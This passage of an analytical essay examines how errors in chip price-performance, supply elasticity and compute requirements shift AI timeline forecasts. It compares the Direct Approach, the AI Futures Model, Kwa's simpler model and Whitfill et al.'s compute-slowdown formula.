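Economists describe how strongly supply responds to price with an elasticity, *ε*. If it is 1, a 1% rise in price leads manufacturers to produce about 1% more. Total spending is price times quantity, so when the whole market's spending rises by a factor of *s*,

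quantity rises by *s*^(*ε*/(1+*ε*)), and price rises by *s*^(1/(1+*ε*)).

| Supply elasticity | Price when spending doubles | Compute when spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output is fixed) | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 1.15 times | 1.7 times |
| Unlimited | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |

A forecast that multiplies spending by a fixed price-performance assumes the last row. Over a few months the first row may be closer, since manufacturers can't add factories that fast. One-year H100 rents rose by nearly 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and on-demand capacity for every type of chip sold out, as The Technology Express reported in *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, open models and newly funded labs. Renters got 28% less computation per dollar within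 five months. At 1.4-fold annual growth in price-performance, making up for that would take almost a year of hardware progress.

Purchase prices have moved much less than rents. But a company that can't buy more chips at the listed price also gets less compute than the spending formula predicts.

One developer can usually increase its budget without much effect on chip prices. But most optimistic spending scenarios assume that all developers increase their budgets together, which would raise prices and lower price-performance. Errors in spending and price-performance then partly offset each other in the compute total. With a supply elasticity of 1, a forecast that underestimates market spending by a factor of two underestimates compute by a factor of only 1.4. A simulation that draws the two inputs independently will exaggerate the range of compute totals.

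The proposed alternative is the supply-side formula that Dean used for *AI 2027*, which contains no prices. They still have an indirect influence, because a developer's share of the world's chips depends on what it can afford. If everyone pays the same price, then

developer's compute = world compute × developer's spending / world spending.

A price error that affects all buyers equally does not change this result. The price matters only when a developer pays more or less than its competitors, as Google does with its TPUs.

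The supply-side formula can also show how much an unrealistic combination of assumptions distorts a forecast, such as the earlier example of spending that doubles every year while price-performance grows 1.4-fold. If chip production grew only as fast as Dean projected, that combination would overestimate compute by a factor of two after three years. However, a twofold error in the developer's share shifts the projected date by as much as a twofold error in price-performance.

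Over longer periods, spending may instead improve price-performance by paying for chip research. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, AI speeds up economic growth, and some of the extra output pays for more AI development. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says that investment in hardware research makes hardware more efficient in the model. Errors in spending and price-performance would then reinforce each other, making the range of compute totals wider than if the errors were independent.

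Epoch AI mentions faster hardware research as a possible result of high investment, but its model-count projection does not include this effect or the effect of scarcity. Short-term forecasts therefore need to allow for scarcity, and long-term ones for faster research. It is unclear how long the change from one effect to the other takes, but building factories and designing new chips both take years.

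### Uncertainty about how much compute is needed

A forecast of when AI will reach some capability also needs an estimate of the compute that capability requires. That estimate is usually far more uncertain than the price of a chip.

The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* shows how large that uncertainty can become. It forecasts transformative AI by comparing affordable effective compute with the amount required, which depends on how many tokens a human judge would have to read to reliably tell a model's writing from an expert's. Epoch AI's 80% interval for this number runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

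To convert it into compute, the model uses a scaling law for the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the lowest possible loss. If a developer chooses *N* and *D* to get the lowest loss from a given budget, the part of the loss above *E* falls in proportion to compute^−0.15. If the number of tokens the judge needs is inversely proportional to that excess loss, doubling the number takes about 90 times as much compute. A twofold error in price-performance then has the same effect as an 11% error in the number of tokens, and Epoch AI's interval for the tokens spans a factor of 111.

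Epoch AI later narrowed the distribution of requirements, partly because the method gives an upper bound. The model's forecast for transformative AI still ranges from 2025 (10th percentile) to 2084 (90th percentile), with a median of 2029. The inputs date from 2023, so the width of this range is now more informative than the dates.

We can calculate when uncertainty about the compute requirement far outweighs hardware error. Suppose compute grows 4.6-fold a year and price-performance is uncertain by a factor of two. The errors in the requirement and in price-performance are independent, so the squares of their logarithms add.

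| Requirement uncertain by a factor of | Date error from the requirement alone | With the hardware error added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known exactly) | 0 | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 5.5 months | 7.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 10 | 18.1 months | 18.9 months | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 1,000 | 4.53 years | 4.55 years | 8 days |

If the requirement is uncertain by more than a factor of about 4.5, the hardware error widens the range of dates by less than 10%. If it is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, refining the price estimate would do little to narrow the forecast. If budgets stay flat, every entry in the table becomes 4.5 times as long, but the proportions stay the same.

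The calculation concerns the width of the range. If a forecaster has systematically overestimated price-performance by a factor of two, every date in the range is 5.5 months too early, however wide the range is. Repeating the simulation won't reveal the mistake, because every run contains it.

The late end of the range of forecast dates is also more sensitive to growth in price-performance than the median is. If transformative AI requires so much compute that it arrives in the 2080s, budgets will probably have stopped growing quickly decades earlier, and most of the growth in compute after that will have come from cheaper computation. A sensitivity test on only the median date would miss this.

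### Timeline models based on measured progress

Newer models extend measured trends in what AI systems can do, rather than relying on comparisons with brains or expert writing. They need less information about price-performance because they don't require an estimate of the absolute cost of a capability.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) projects when AI could replace the whole coding staff of an AI company. It starts from the trend in time horizons and adjusts for changes in compute, staff and how much research AI systems do themselves. Its median date for a closely related milestone, the superhuman coder, is about five years later than that of the time-horizon forecast behind *AI 2027*.

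| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI doing AI research | 2 years |
| Revised parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments now limits progress | 1 year |

Slower growth in compute and staff together thus accounts for a fifth of the change. The model's developers expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before, and this assumption matters more than any row of the table. With one developer's settings, assuming a constant doubling time instead moves the date for full coding automation from 2029 to 2034. AI Futures Project also says that in most of its simulations, most progress comes from software.

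*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, METR, 2026) cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8. In the model, software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then growth slows from 2-fold to 1.25-fold a year between 2030 and 2058. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the two parameters that matter most are how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much extra automation a given gain in effective compute brings.

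Kwa used the same path for compute in every simulation, so this doesn't show that compute matters little. His equations do imply that an error in compute by a constant factor would cancel out, and that only an error in its growth would change the date. He sets the other parameters to match the software progress and automation he estimated for January 2026. If every compute figure, past and future, were twice as high, the amount needed for a given degree of automation would also double, and the date would stay the same.

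Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a much larger role. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only when developers spend more compute on experiments. From these assumptions and the steady growth of time horizons and compute since 2019, they derive

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth / past compute growth.

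These are growth rates in logarithms, so if compute growth halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. But Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if the number of human researchers kept growing as before, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, the formula gives a date of 2033 instead of 2029 for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

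The formula assumes that the time horizon rises by a constant percentage for each percentage increase in compute, and the evidence for this is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, or 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. But the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

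The dates also depend on a past doubling time of seven months. AI Futures Project puts the recent doubling time at about four months. If that pace continued, a one-month horizon might arrive before OpenAI's spending slows, avoiding most of the delay.

The same formula shows when price-performance matters. Whitfill and colleagues calculate compute from spending and assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Let *s* be the logarithm of the past annual growth factor of spending, *s*′ the same for the future, and *p* the logarithm for price-performance. The time horizon then grows at

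(*s*′ + *p*) / (*s* + *p*)

times its past rate. If spending keeps growing as before, the ratio is 1 whatever the value of *p*, so an error in price-performance has no effect. If spending goes flat, the ratio becomes *p* / (*s* + *p*), which depends heavily on *p*.

For example, suppose spending has tripled every year and then stops growing, and the time horizon has doubled every seven months.

| Price-performance doubles every | Horizon growth as a share of its past rate | New doubling time | Time for five doublings |
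|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 27% | 26 months | 10.8 years |
| 2.5 years | 20% | 35 months | 14.5 years |

The disagreement over price-performance, which had no effect while spending was growing, now moves the date by almost four years.

If Whitfill and colleagues' assumption about algorithms holds, algorithmic progress no longer reduces the delay caused by level errors. With threefold annual progress regardless of compute, a twofold error caused a delay of about six months under flat budgets. If algorithms improve only through experiments, half as much compute also means fewer experiments and slower progress, so the delay returns to about two years. AI systems that did much of the research themselves could weaken this link, but only if their work didn't require equally large experiments.
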